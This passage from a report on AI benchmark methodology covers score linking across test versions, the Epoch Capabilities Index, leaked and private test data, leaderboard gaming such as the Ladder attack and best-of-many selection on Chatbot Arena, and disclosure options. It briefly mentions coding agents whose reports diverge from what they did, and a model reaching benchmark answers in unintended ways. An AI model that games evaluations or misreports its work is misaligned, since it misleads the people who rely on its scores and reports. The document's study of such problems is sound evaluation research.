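Adaptive tests have their own exposure problem because they repeatedly select the most informative items. Fluid Benchmarking starts with the same item every time. ATLAS instead picks at random from the five most informative items, and on average, each item in its bank was shown to no more than 12% of models. An evaluator with a private bank should randomize selection in a similar way, because otherwise its best items will leak first.

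### Using shared models, or running everything again

An evaluator can link two versions of a test without reusing old questions by running the same models on both. The evaluator then compares each model's two scores to work out a conversion from one scale to the other.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's time horizon using the seven models that had results on both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 2.6.

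So the new version probably stretches the differences between models. If one model's time horizon was 32 times as long as another's on version 1.0, the fitted line predicts that it would be about 65 times as long on version 1.1. Anyone who combined old and new results without converting them could mistake the change of version for faster progress. But the interval only just excludes a ratio of 2.0, which would mean no stretching, and seven models are too few to be sure. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure in the slope would take about 31 shared models, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven.

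The simplest solution is to run the old models on the new version instead of converting their old scores. This costs more, but it is sometimes the only method that works, because a conversion that turns higher old scores into higher new ones can't change the order of the models. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Software* that repairs to Terminal-Bench raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points and moved some entries by up to three places. Adding the average gain to each old score would have left those entries in the wrong order.

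A rerun has to keep the old harness settings, or test the old and new settings separately. On Terminal-Bench, two harnesses running GPT-5.4 scored 20 points apart until a longer time limit closed the gap. If an evaluator repaired the tasks and extended the limit in the same update, a rerun would give correct new scores, but nobody could tell how much of the change came from the repairs and how much from the longer limit.

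### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same reasoning can join entirely different benchmarks, as long as enough models have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. It is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single item.

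Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 80% on the first and 40% on the second, which puts X about 14 points above the difficulty of the first and 4 points below that of the second. The second benchmark is therefore about 18 points harder. Model Y took only the first and scored 90%, which puts Y about 22 points above its difficulty. Model Z took only the second and scored 50%, which puts Z level with the second benchmark's difficulty and so about 18 points above the first's. Y is therefore about 4 points ahead of Z, even though they took different benchmarks.

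This comparison depends heavily on X. If X had seen some answers to the first benchmark and would otherwise have scored 70% on it, the second benchmark would be only about 12.5 points harder and Y's lead over Z would be more than nine points. X's contamination would have made Z look closer to Y than it was. If many models had taken both benchmarks, one misleading score would matter much less.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% credible interval for every other model.

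The slope determines how many points a model must gain for its expected score to rise by a given amount. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model would have to gain about 35 points for its expected score on WeirdML to rise from 20% to 80%, but only about 13 points for the same rise on ARC-AGI.

Scores near 0% or 100% are harder to use. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points, while going from 1% to 2% corresponds to seven, so one or two lucky answers can matter a lot. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks because most models score close to zero on them.

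Epoch AI estimates everything together, so a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives this as the reason an old model's ECI may change even when that model hasn't been tested again. Anyone quoting an ECI value should therefore give the date.

Another weakness is the use of average scores instead of answers to individual items. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers would be the same. CAISI works with individual tasks and sets the weights itself, counting each of five subject areas equally.

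Missing scores are a problem for every method of this kind, because developers may report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. A textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab recommends accounting for the reasons results are missing. Epoch AI reduces the bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model performed similarly to rivals only two months old.

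### Do models have one ability?

All these comparisons assume that a single number describes how good a model is, at least within one test. There is fairly good evidence that one number captures a lot. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) gave each model one ability score for all datasets and predicted held-out answers. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the method gave the correct one a higher chance of being correct 83% of the time. Part of that success comes from knowing which questions are easy, so it is weaker evidence for a single ability than it looks.

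In a more demanding check, Ho and colleagues tested how well their capability scores predicted METR's time horizons. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

But the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where images were taken, on which Gemini models did better than predicted. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored 46% to Opus's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The overall ratings, 800 for DeepSeek and 999 for Opus, are a correct summary but don't help someone choose a model for mathematics.

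A single scale of ability doesn't fit both people and models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and barely better than guessing on tests like GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single ability can produce both patterns, so the index uses four. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) starts with a single ranking of models and adds an optional correction for particular tasks.

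Modeling more abilities isn't always better, because each one needs more data. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability per benchmark than with several per benchmark or a single ability for all six benchmarks. For a revised version of one test, a single ability is a sensible default. For an index that covers subjects as different as coding and medical advice, separate scores by subject are safer, and Epoch AI publishes some for mathematics and software engineering.

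### Are there enough strong models?

Tests for people may have many thousands of candidates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test takers and far more items, and that the models' abilities are often bunched together. The usual estimation methods weren't designed for such data.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports more encouraging results with only 12 models. When the researchers re-estimated the difficulties leaving out one model at a time, the average correlation with the original estimates was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. No single model therefore controls the results, but the high correlations don't show that the estimates are right, since any two of these calibrations share most of their models.

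The hardest items are the biggest problem. If none of 12 equally good models solves an item, their true chance of solving it could be anywhere from practically zero to 22%. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model will quickly reach those items in an adaptive test, and the test will have no basis for choosing between them. Evaluators have to recalibrate the bank with each new generation of models, and until they do, the reported standard error will be too small for the models people care about most.

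*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, shows how quickly a typical score range can go out of date. Its makers chose questions on which a group of models, fixed on 24 August 2026, would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had scored 91.6%. The test still separated the models well, so its ranking remained useful even though the original range no longer described typical scores.

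### When to start a new series

A link can make two scales agree numerically even if the tests measure different things. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. Costa compared six models on both tests. A conversion slope of 1 would mean that the new test only shifts the scores. The slope was 0.98 with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, but 1.31 with ordinary percentages and 1.98 with the logarithm of the score, so whether MMLU-Pro stretches the differences between models depends on the choice of scale. Six models are too few to settle which scale is right, and even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

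An evaluator should start a new series in any of these cases:

- The construct has changed, for example from fixing small bugs to building whole projects.
- The anchor items disagree about the size of the shift, and removing a few suspicious ones doesn't solve the problem.
- The models that took both versions score near zero on the new one or near the maximum on the old one, so their scores say little about how the scales correspond.
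- Reruns change the order of the models by more than chance would explain, and too few old models are available to run them all again.

An evaluator who corrects only the answer key doesn't need to start a new series if all the stored answers can be rescored. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. After changes that large, it is safer to treat the two versions as separate benchmarks in any joint estimate such as the ECI.

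An index that changes its tests and weights, as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index did repeatedly in 2026, also needs a new series each time. Raschka (2026) shows how to present one in his online gallery of model designs, where he lists scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 of the index separately, without converting between them. On 2 November, 87 of the gallery's 110 entries had a matching page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0. He marks the others "N/A" for that version, which is inconvenient for readers but honest.

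### Models that nobody can run any more

Companies withdraw old models, sometimes within months, and an evaluator can't run a withdrawn model on a new version of the test. If the evaluator saved the model's full answers, it can still regrade them with a new grader or a corrected key. If it saved only a record of which items the model got right, it can still remove faulty items and recalculate the score, but the total score alone isn't enough to do either.

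A withdrawn model's score on new items can only be predicted. Suppose the model had an ability of 1.0 on the spring scale, and the autumn version has equal numbers of items with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on that scale. If every item has a discrimination of a = 1, the model's chances of answering correctly are 73%, 50% and 27%, so its expected score is 50%. The evaluator should label this as an estimate and give a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the link between the versions. The estimate can't reflect any special weakness the model might have had on the new items.

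These errors build up over a long series of versions. If each link between neighbouring versions has an independent standard error of 0.1, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.3, which is as large as the new model's lead in the spring and autumn example.

Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models on every version of the test, since nobody can withdraw a model that the evaluator has already downloaded. The panel should cover a wide range of ability, because models that all score about the same can show that the scale has shifted but not that it has stretched. Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so they won't be enough to calibrate the hardest items. For those items, the evaluator needs to run the leading closed models on both the old and new versions, so the new version must be ready before those models are withdrawn.

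## Does keeping test data secret make a test more trustworthy?

If a test's questions are public, anyone can check how the evaluator linked its old and new versions. If the evaluator hides them to protect the scores, readers have to take more on trust. Whether secrecy is worthwhile depends on how well it protects the scores and on who can see the questions anyway.

### What outsiders can do with a public test

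HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a collection of tests that Stanford researchers introduced in 2022. It covers 42 scenarios in fields such as medicine and law. Its makers publish the questions, prompts, model outputs and scoring code. Truong and colleagues compare five well-known tests and rank HELM as the most open because both its content and its design are public.

A researcher who doubts a HELM score can run the model again with the same prompts. If the new score is lower, they can check the saved outputs to see whether the model gave different answers or the grader marked similar answers differently. Everyone also has the same access, so a university group with a new model can test it the same day without asking the evaluator for permission.

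Public outputs also let people study individual failures, which a total score doesn't show. Two models could each get 80% on MedQA, the medical exam questions in HELM, with one failing mostly on drug doses and the other on diagnoses. A hospital choosing between them would need to read their wrong answers to see this difference.

Outsiders find mistakes too, such as the wrong answer to a SVAMP question about bags of cookies. But publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it carefully. GSM8K had been public for about four years when researchers found 16 more faulty questions in it.

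### Small models that beat the leaderboard

The same openness makes cheating easy. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained six language models on the test questions and answers from HELM-lite, a version of HELM with ten scenarios. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 23 million and 220 million parameters.

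In one design, they trained a model on a single scenario and tested it on all ten. After training on MMLU, a version of BART, an older language model, scored 89.7% on MMLU and less than 3% on each of the other nine. In the other design, they trained on nine scenarios and tested on the tenth. The table compares the scores of three sizes of BART from this design with the best scores on the HELM-lite leaderboard on 1 May 2025.

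| Scenario | Best on the leaderboard, % | BART, 139 million parameters | BART, 69 million | BART, 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 87.0 | 88.5 | 82.8 |
| MedQA | 86.3 (GPT-4o) | 91.2 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| LegalBench | 75.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| GSM8K | 95.6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 99.4 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| MATH | 92.0 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 92.2 | 93.5 | 84.3 |
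| OpenBookQA, not used in training | 97.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two larger versions beat the leaders on all nine scenarios they had trained on, and the smallest did so on eight. Guessing would score about 25% on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so a score of zero suggests that the models weren't answering in the required format.

Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. The inflated scores are easy to spot because nobody would believe that a model with 23 million parameters knows more law than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and because its performance collapses on the tenth scenario. A large model trained on the same nine scenarios would probably still do well on the tenth, so its inflated scores would be much harder to notice.

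*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found leaked test questions in some public base models. A researcher who builds on one of these models can also publish an inflated score without knowing it.

### Incentives when the scoring is uncertain

Truong and colleagues also support secrecy with two models, from economics and computer science, of how people behave when they know exactly how they will be judged.

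Braverman and Garg (2020) studied people who can spend money or effort changing their features to get a better result from a classifier. For AI, the classifier is the benchmark, and changing features means adapting a model to it. Braverman and Garg measured efficiency as the classifier's accuracy minus what people spend on changing their features, and showed that the most efficient classifier has to include some randomness. For example, if the pass mark is fixed at 70, someone at 69 has a strong reason to work for one more point, but much less reason if each extra point only slightly raises the chance of passing. Hidden questions that keep changing create similar uncertainty for a developer.

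Ederer and colleagues (2018) considered an employer who rewards a worker for several tasks but doesn't reveal how much each one counts. The worker knows only that the employer will pick one of two sets of weights at random. Suppose a developer could spend its whole budget to raise its model's coding score by 10 points or its mathematics score by 9. If both subjects count equally, spending everything on coding raises the overall score by 5 points, and splitting the budget evenly raises it by 4.75, so the developer will neglect mathematics.

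Now suppose the evaluator will choose one subject at random to get 80% of the weight and give the other 20%. Putting everything into coding would raise the overall score by either 8 points or 2. Splitting the effort evenly between the two subjects would raise it by 4.9 or 4.6, which a cautious developer may prefer.

The result depends on that caution, and a developer that cares only about being first on a leaderboard may be willing to gamble on the 8 points. The result also assumes that the developer knows better than the evaluator which subject is easier to improve. In Braverman and Garg's model, changing one's features only wastes effort, whereas preparing for a mathematics test may make a language model better at mathematics. Truong and colleagues accept that openness can be the better policy if preparation leads to real improvement.

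Neither model covers leaked questions. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the worker knows both possible sets of weights, so the result supports keeping people uncertain about the scoring more than keeping it completely secret. Braverman and Garg considered it impractical to keep a classifier secret, because some information would leak over time.

### Do private tests last longer?

Akhtar and colleagues compared saturation in 56 public tests and four private ones. They found no meaningful difference and rejected the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. They advise evaluators not to rely on private questions alone to keep a test useful.

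That advice is sensible, but four private tests are too few to show much. Of all 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation. If secrecy made no difference, all four private tests would fall outside those two categories by chance about 6% of the time. So even if none of them had shown high or very high saturation, a simple count would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

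The study also doesn't show whether scores on private tests are more trustworthy. Its saturation index is based on how close the leading models' scores are, and those scores can converge because the models have all become good at the task. FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems are mostly private, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Contamination can even make a test look less saturated, because if only the top model has seen the answers, its lead grows and the index falls.

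A more direct check is to compare the same models on public and private questions of the same kind. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately from its public and private questions. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public questions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, found rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between its released and hidden questions for 13 models.

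Both tests were new, so models probably had little chance to train on the public questions. The results show that the two halves were well matched at the start, so a gap that appears later would be a good reason to suspect a leak.

The size of such a gap may depend on the kind of work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that the 16-point gap found on part of TruthfulQA doesn't show that large software projects have a similar one.

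### How a hidden test wears out

A person who takes the SAT, the US college admission test, will remember only a few of its questions, but a company that runs a commercial model receives every question in full and can store them. Although the evaluator keeps the answer key, the company could ask experts or a stronger model to work out the answers.

An evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending the test questions to the model's maker. Over time, the makers of closed models may therefore learn more about a private test than the makers of open ones. The US standards institute NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests from the companies that take part, often even after a test has ended.

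Published scores also reveal something about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions like those on the website Kaggle, where participants submit answers and see a score but not the answer key. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject.

1. Submit many lists of random answers to yes-or-no questions.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of these lists gave.

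Each list from the second step tends to be right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On a test of 400 questions, 100 random lists would raise the score to about 61%, but the attacker would still get only 50% on new questions. AI developers are unlikely to submit random answers, but they can try many versions of a model and keep whatever raises the score, which exploits the same information.

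### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to reveal a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. The evaluator chooses a step size, η. If a submission beats the displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it keeps showing the old one.

Suppose η is one percentage point and the leaderboard shows 70%. A submission that scores 70.6% leaves the displayed score at 70%, and one that scores 71.4% raises it to 71%. The participant can't tell which of two small changes helped more, so the attack with random lists no longer works well.

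The guarantee concerns the gap between the displayed score and the true score of the participant's best submission so far. For a test of n items, after t submissions,

P(gap > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1),

where ε is any positive margin. This holds however cleverly the participant uses earlier scores to choose the next submission. With a well-chosen η, the possible error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the total number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore multiply the error by 10 on an ordinary leaderboard, but would raise the Ladder's limit by only about 26%.

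The guarantee is too weak to be of much direct use for tests of normal size. With 4,000 items and 100 submissions, the formula ensures only that the displayed score is within about 20 percentage points of the true score, with 95% probability. Halving that margin would take about eight times as many items.

In experiments, the Ladder did far better than that. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size from the noise in the scores. They simulated the random-answer attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The standard leaderboard soon showed scores that were much too good, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They also used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions. Only a few of the top ten changed places, so the Ladder did little harm to honest participants.

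Keeping test data secret can't help once a company has stored the questions. It also works less well if one participant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that submits many anonymous versions of a model has much the same advantage as a participant with many accounts.

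### How much harm does reuse do?

The damage from repeated testing has usually been smaller than the theoretical worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. During each competition, participants saw their scores on one part of the test data, and Kaggle ranked them on another part at the end. If participants had overfitted to the first part, their scores on the second should have been lower.

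There were few signs of this. Even among the best submissions, the likely effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a test with only 90 public items and another whose roughly 4,000 items came from seven people. An evaluator with a small private test therefore has more reason to limit submissions.

Image recognition gave similar results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of pictures that the field had used for years. Accuracy fell on the new pictures, but models that did better on the old ones generally did better on the new ones too. The paper's explanation is that models tend to make similar mistakes, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a lucky fit than trying the same number of unrelated models. Blum and Hardt suggest another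 reason. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best already behave as the Ladder would force them to.

A more recent experiment shows when reusing test data becomes unfair. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 versions of small image, text and signal models. Each run included 30 versions of one model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They chose the best version once with separate validation data and once with the test data.

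Using the test data for selection raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language test. When only one model had this advantage, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. When every model had it, scores were still inflated but the rankings hardly changed, with a model moving up in only two of the 40 cases.

The models in this study had at most 142 million parameters, and their settings were chosen at random rather than based on earlier results, so a determined developer could gain more. All of this research also concerns choosing between models by their scores, but a developer who trains directly on the answers can gain far more, as the HELM experiment shows.

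### The best of 27

An evaluator can keep every question secret and still publish misleading scores if developers choose which results to show. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck makes their scores vary independently around the same average. The highest score will be about two standard deviations above that average. The company can release that version with its score and not disclose the other 26 results.

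This became a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, whose questions are hidden in the sense that nobody knows what the next visitor will ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4 and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic groups. Developers could see the results and didn't have to publish them.

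To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models scored between those.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. The copies' scores are therefore not evidence of a fault in the ratings. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two such scores benefits from the random difference between them.

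The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. One passage of the paper by Singh and colleagues gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and it estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, with 3,000 votes.

The table shows how much luck alone would add for equally good versions. The margins of error for the two identical copies correspond to a standard deviation of about 11 points, and LMArena's estimate corresponds to about 5.

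| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | In points, if the standard deviation is 5 | In points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Luck alone is therefore unlikely to add 100 points. Versions of a model usually differ in quality too, so the chosen version keeps the part of its lead that comes from higher quality. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best version is good, but "best" means the one Arena's visitors prefer, which may not be the best for other work.

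Luck would usually matter less on a fixed test than the table suggests, because similar versions of a model get most of the same questions right. On Arena, each version faces different visitors and questions, so the versions' luck is largely independent.

Singh and colleagues were also concerned about unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they entered three versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also replaced 70% of a small model's training data with Arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

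LMArena objected that the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge. It also said that any developer could test versions privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Most of the paper's senior researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

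### What Arena changed

Some of the rules changed after a separate problem with Llama 4. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Leaderboard readers could easily have thought that the score was for the model they could download.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The mark would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The rule would not have applied to a company that tested exactly 10 versions, which could still expect a lead of about one and a half standard deviations.

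Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* and dated 30 April 2026, have no such threshold. Arena marks the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who want a score shortly before a public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model that turns out to be different. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from comparisons without notice, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

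Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck, provided there are enough of them. If Arena combines 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of a lucky lead will remain, while counting only the fresh votes will remove all of it.

Arena's rules still let developers test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently. It also shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, so a company that tests more versions can still collect more data.

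### Who can see the private questions?

Keeping test data secret is unfair if one competitor can see it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public.

OpenAI could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, even if it never trains on them. That kind of unequal reuse changed many rankings in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, though the gains were at most a few points. Training on the problems or their solutions could raise scores much more. Access isn't evidence of cheating, and a total score can't show whether OpenAI did either of these things.

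Access probably doesn't explain all of OpenAI's success in mathematics, because GPT-6 Astra also solved problems in other tests, FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof, which had no published answers to leak. These results are good evidence that Astra is strong at mathematics, but they don't show that its exact score on FrontierMath is fair.

With so few problems public, hardly anyone outside Epoch AI could have found the errors it later corrected. But it disclosed the funding, the access and the corrections, so readers can judge the risk.

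Commercial evaluators can have conflicts of interest even if no competitor sees the questions. Truong and colleagues draw on work by Bansal and Maini (2025) about private data curators, companies that prepare data for AI developers and may also run hidden tests of those developers' models. An evaluator that sells access or advice to a developer has a reason to favour tests on which that developer's models do well.

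If the same experts write a client's training data and the private test, the client's model may become familiar with their style and favourite topics, even if no test questions leak. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, also runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with private questions. Someone who suspects that a HELM test favours one company can read the questions and look for a pattern, but with SEAL they would have to rely on Scale AI or a reviewer it has given access.

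## What can evaluators publish instead of the test data?

Truong and colleagues propose as a general rule that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Outsiders wouldn't see the questions or answer keys, but they would know what the test is meant to measure and what evidence there is that it does.

### Private content and public design

The proposal draws on five existing tests.

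| Test | What stays hidden | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | The current questions | Test specifications, the reasoning behind them, and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different groups |
| NIST's face recognition tests | The images | Protocols, standard error rates and analyses of mistakes, including differences between demographic groups |
| Scale AI's SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad subject areas and a general account of the method |
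| Chatbot Arena | What the next visitor will ask | The voting procedure and the rating formula |
| HELM | Very little, apart from some medical items that could expose patients | Nearly everything, including prompts, outputs and scoring code |

The SAT and the NIST tests come closest to the proposal. Someone who has never seen a current SAT question can still find out whether the scores predict college grades. The equivalent for a coding benchmark would be a study of whether higher-scoring models write more code that companies accept.

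Five case studies can't show that publishing a test's design is what makes people trust it. Truong and colleagues attribute NIST's credibility partly to its being a government body with no commercial stake in the results. A company that published equally good protocols might be trusted less.

The proposal is also inconsistent about scoring. Truong and colleagues say evaluators should hide the rule for matching answers to the answer key and the method for combining results. They argue that developers can optimise for Chatbot Arena's rating formula because it is public and fixed. But elsewhere they want evaluators to publish scoring criteria and methods.

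Outside critics need the scoring rule. Without it, they would be unlikely to discover that a grader rejects "$4.00" because the answer key has "4". They also couldn't calculate how much of a model's lead in an index comes from a change in how the index weights its components.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that hiding the rule can backfire in other ways. They cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who showed that a hidden classifier can be less accurate than a public one if its designer doesn't know how participants think it works. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) found that how well a group can improve under a hidden rule depends on the information its members share. A company that has tested dozens of models could similarly learn more about a hidden scoring rule than a university group that has tested only one.

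A reasonable compromise is to hide only the scoring weights and reveal them when the scores are published. The evaluator could choose the weights at random from two announced sets, as in Ederer and colleagues' model, and critics could check every calculation after the release.

### What each kind of disclosure can answer

| Disclosure | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
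| Construct and validity studies | Does the test measure the ability I care about? | Whether the hidden items fit the description |
| Scoring code, rubrics and judges' prompts | Would a correct answer in an unusual format get credit? | Whether the answer keys are right |
| Sample items | What are the tasks like? | Whether the samples are typical |
| Logs | Did the model fail, or did the harness? | Failures on items whose logs stay private |
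| Results for each item | Could chance explain the gap between two models? | What is wrong with an item that looks suspicious |
| Change log | Why is this score different from last month's? | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Inspection by auditors | Are the hidden items and keys sound? | Whether the auditors are competent and independent |
| Release after retirement | Were the old scores right? | Whether the current test is any better |

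Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, describe a benchmark that tests grammar and translation in 30 languages and combines several of these options. They publish the prompts, the rubric, the procedures for writing and checking items, and all the results, but withhold the live test sentences and the notes on meaning that the judges use.

Readers need M-GATE's published design to interpret its grammar scores. The score is a correlation between a model's verdicts and the correct ones, so guessing gives about 0 and a perfect record 1. The best models reach only 0.36, which readers could mistake for a general weakness in grammar if they didn't know that linguists had chosen the hardest sentences they could find. On ordinary errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.36 to 0.94.

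Burkert and colleagues also release about ten to twenty sample sentences per language, which they wrote for the test but never used in it. This keeps the test sentences private. The hardest sentences went into the test, however, so the samples may be easier and are a better guide to the test's format than to its difficulty.

Of FrontierMath's twelve public problems, ten are from Tiers 1-3 and two are from Tier 4. Even if the twelve were a random sample and experts found no faults in them, up to 22% of the other problems could still be faulty. Two problems are far too few to estimate the error rate in Tier 4.

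The public problems are more useful for checking the harness. Epoch AI says the best way to understand the evaluation settings is to read the logs of models' attempts at these problems. It can't safely publish the logs for the private problems, because a model often restates the question while working on it. For private problems, an evaluator can still publish the time taken, the number of tool calls, and whether the run ended in an error.

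Evaluators can publish the results for each test question, which lets outsiders recalculate a score without seeing the questions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares what coding agents did with what they reported, comes with stored scores for 4,799 valid test questions and a program that recomputes the main result from them. Its documentation describes this as a numerical reproduction rather than an independent rerun. Any mistakes a judge made in the stored scores will carry over into the recomputed result.

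Such results can also reveal the answers. If a company has stored a hidden set of yes-or-no questions and its own model's replies, a published list of which replies were right would give it the whole answer key. Shuffling the list helps only a little if it includes several of the company's models, because the company can match rows to questions by where its models disagreed. M-GATE would be vulnerable to this because its protection depends partly on giving companies the sentences without telling them which contain errors.

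A good change log records both the new score and how it was corrected. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists two corrections on BrowseComp, a test of web research. For a single agent, it found three more answers that the model had reached in an unintended way, marked them wrong, and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11 such answers and reran those questions with the leaks removed. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

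Both scores fell by the same amount, but the single agent did not get a second attempt at its three questions. Readers can account for this difference only because Anthropic recorded the method.

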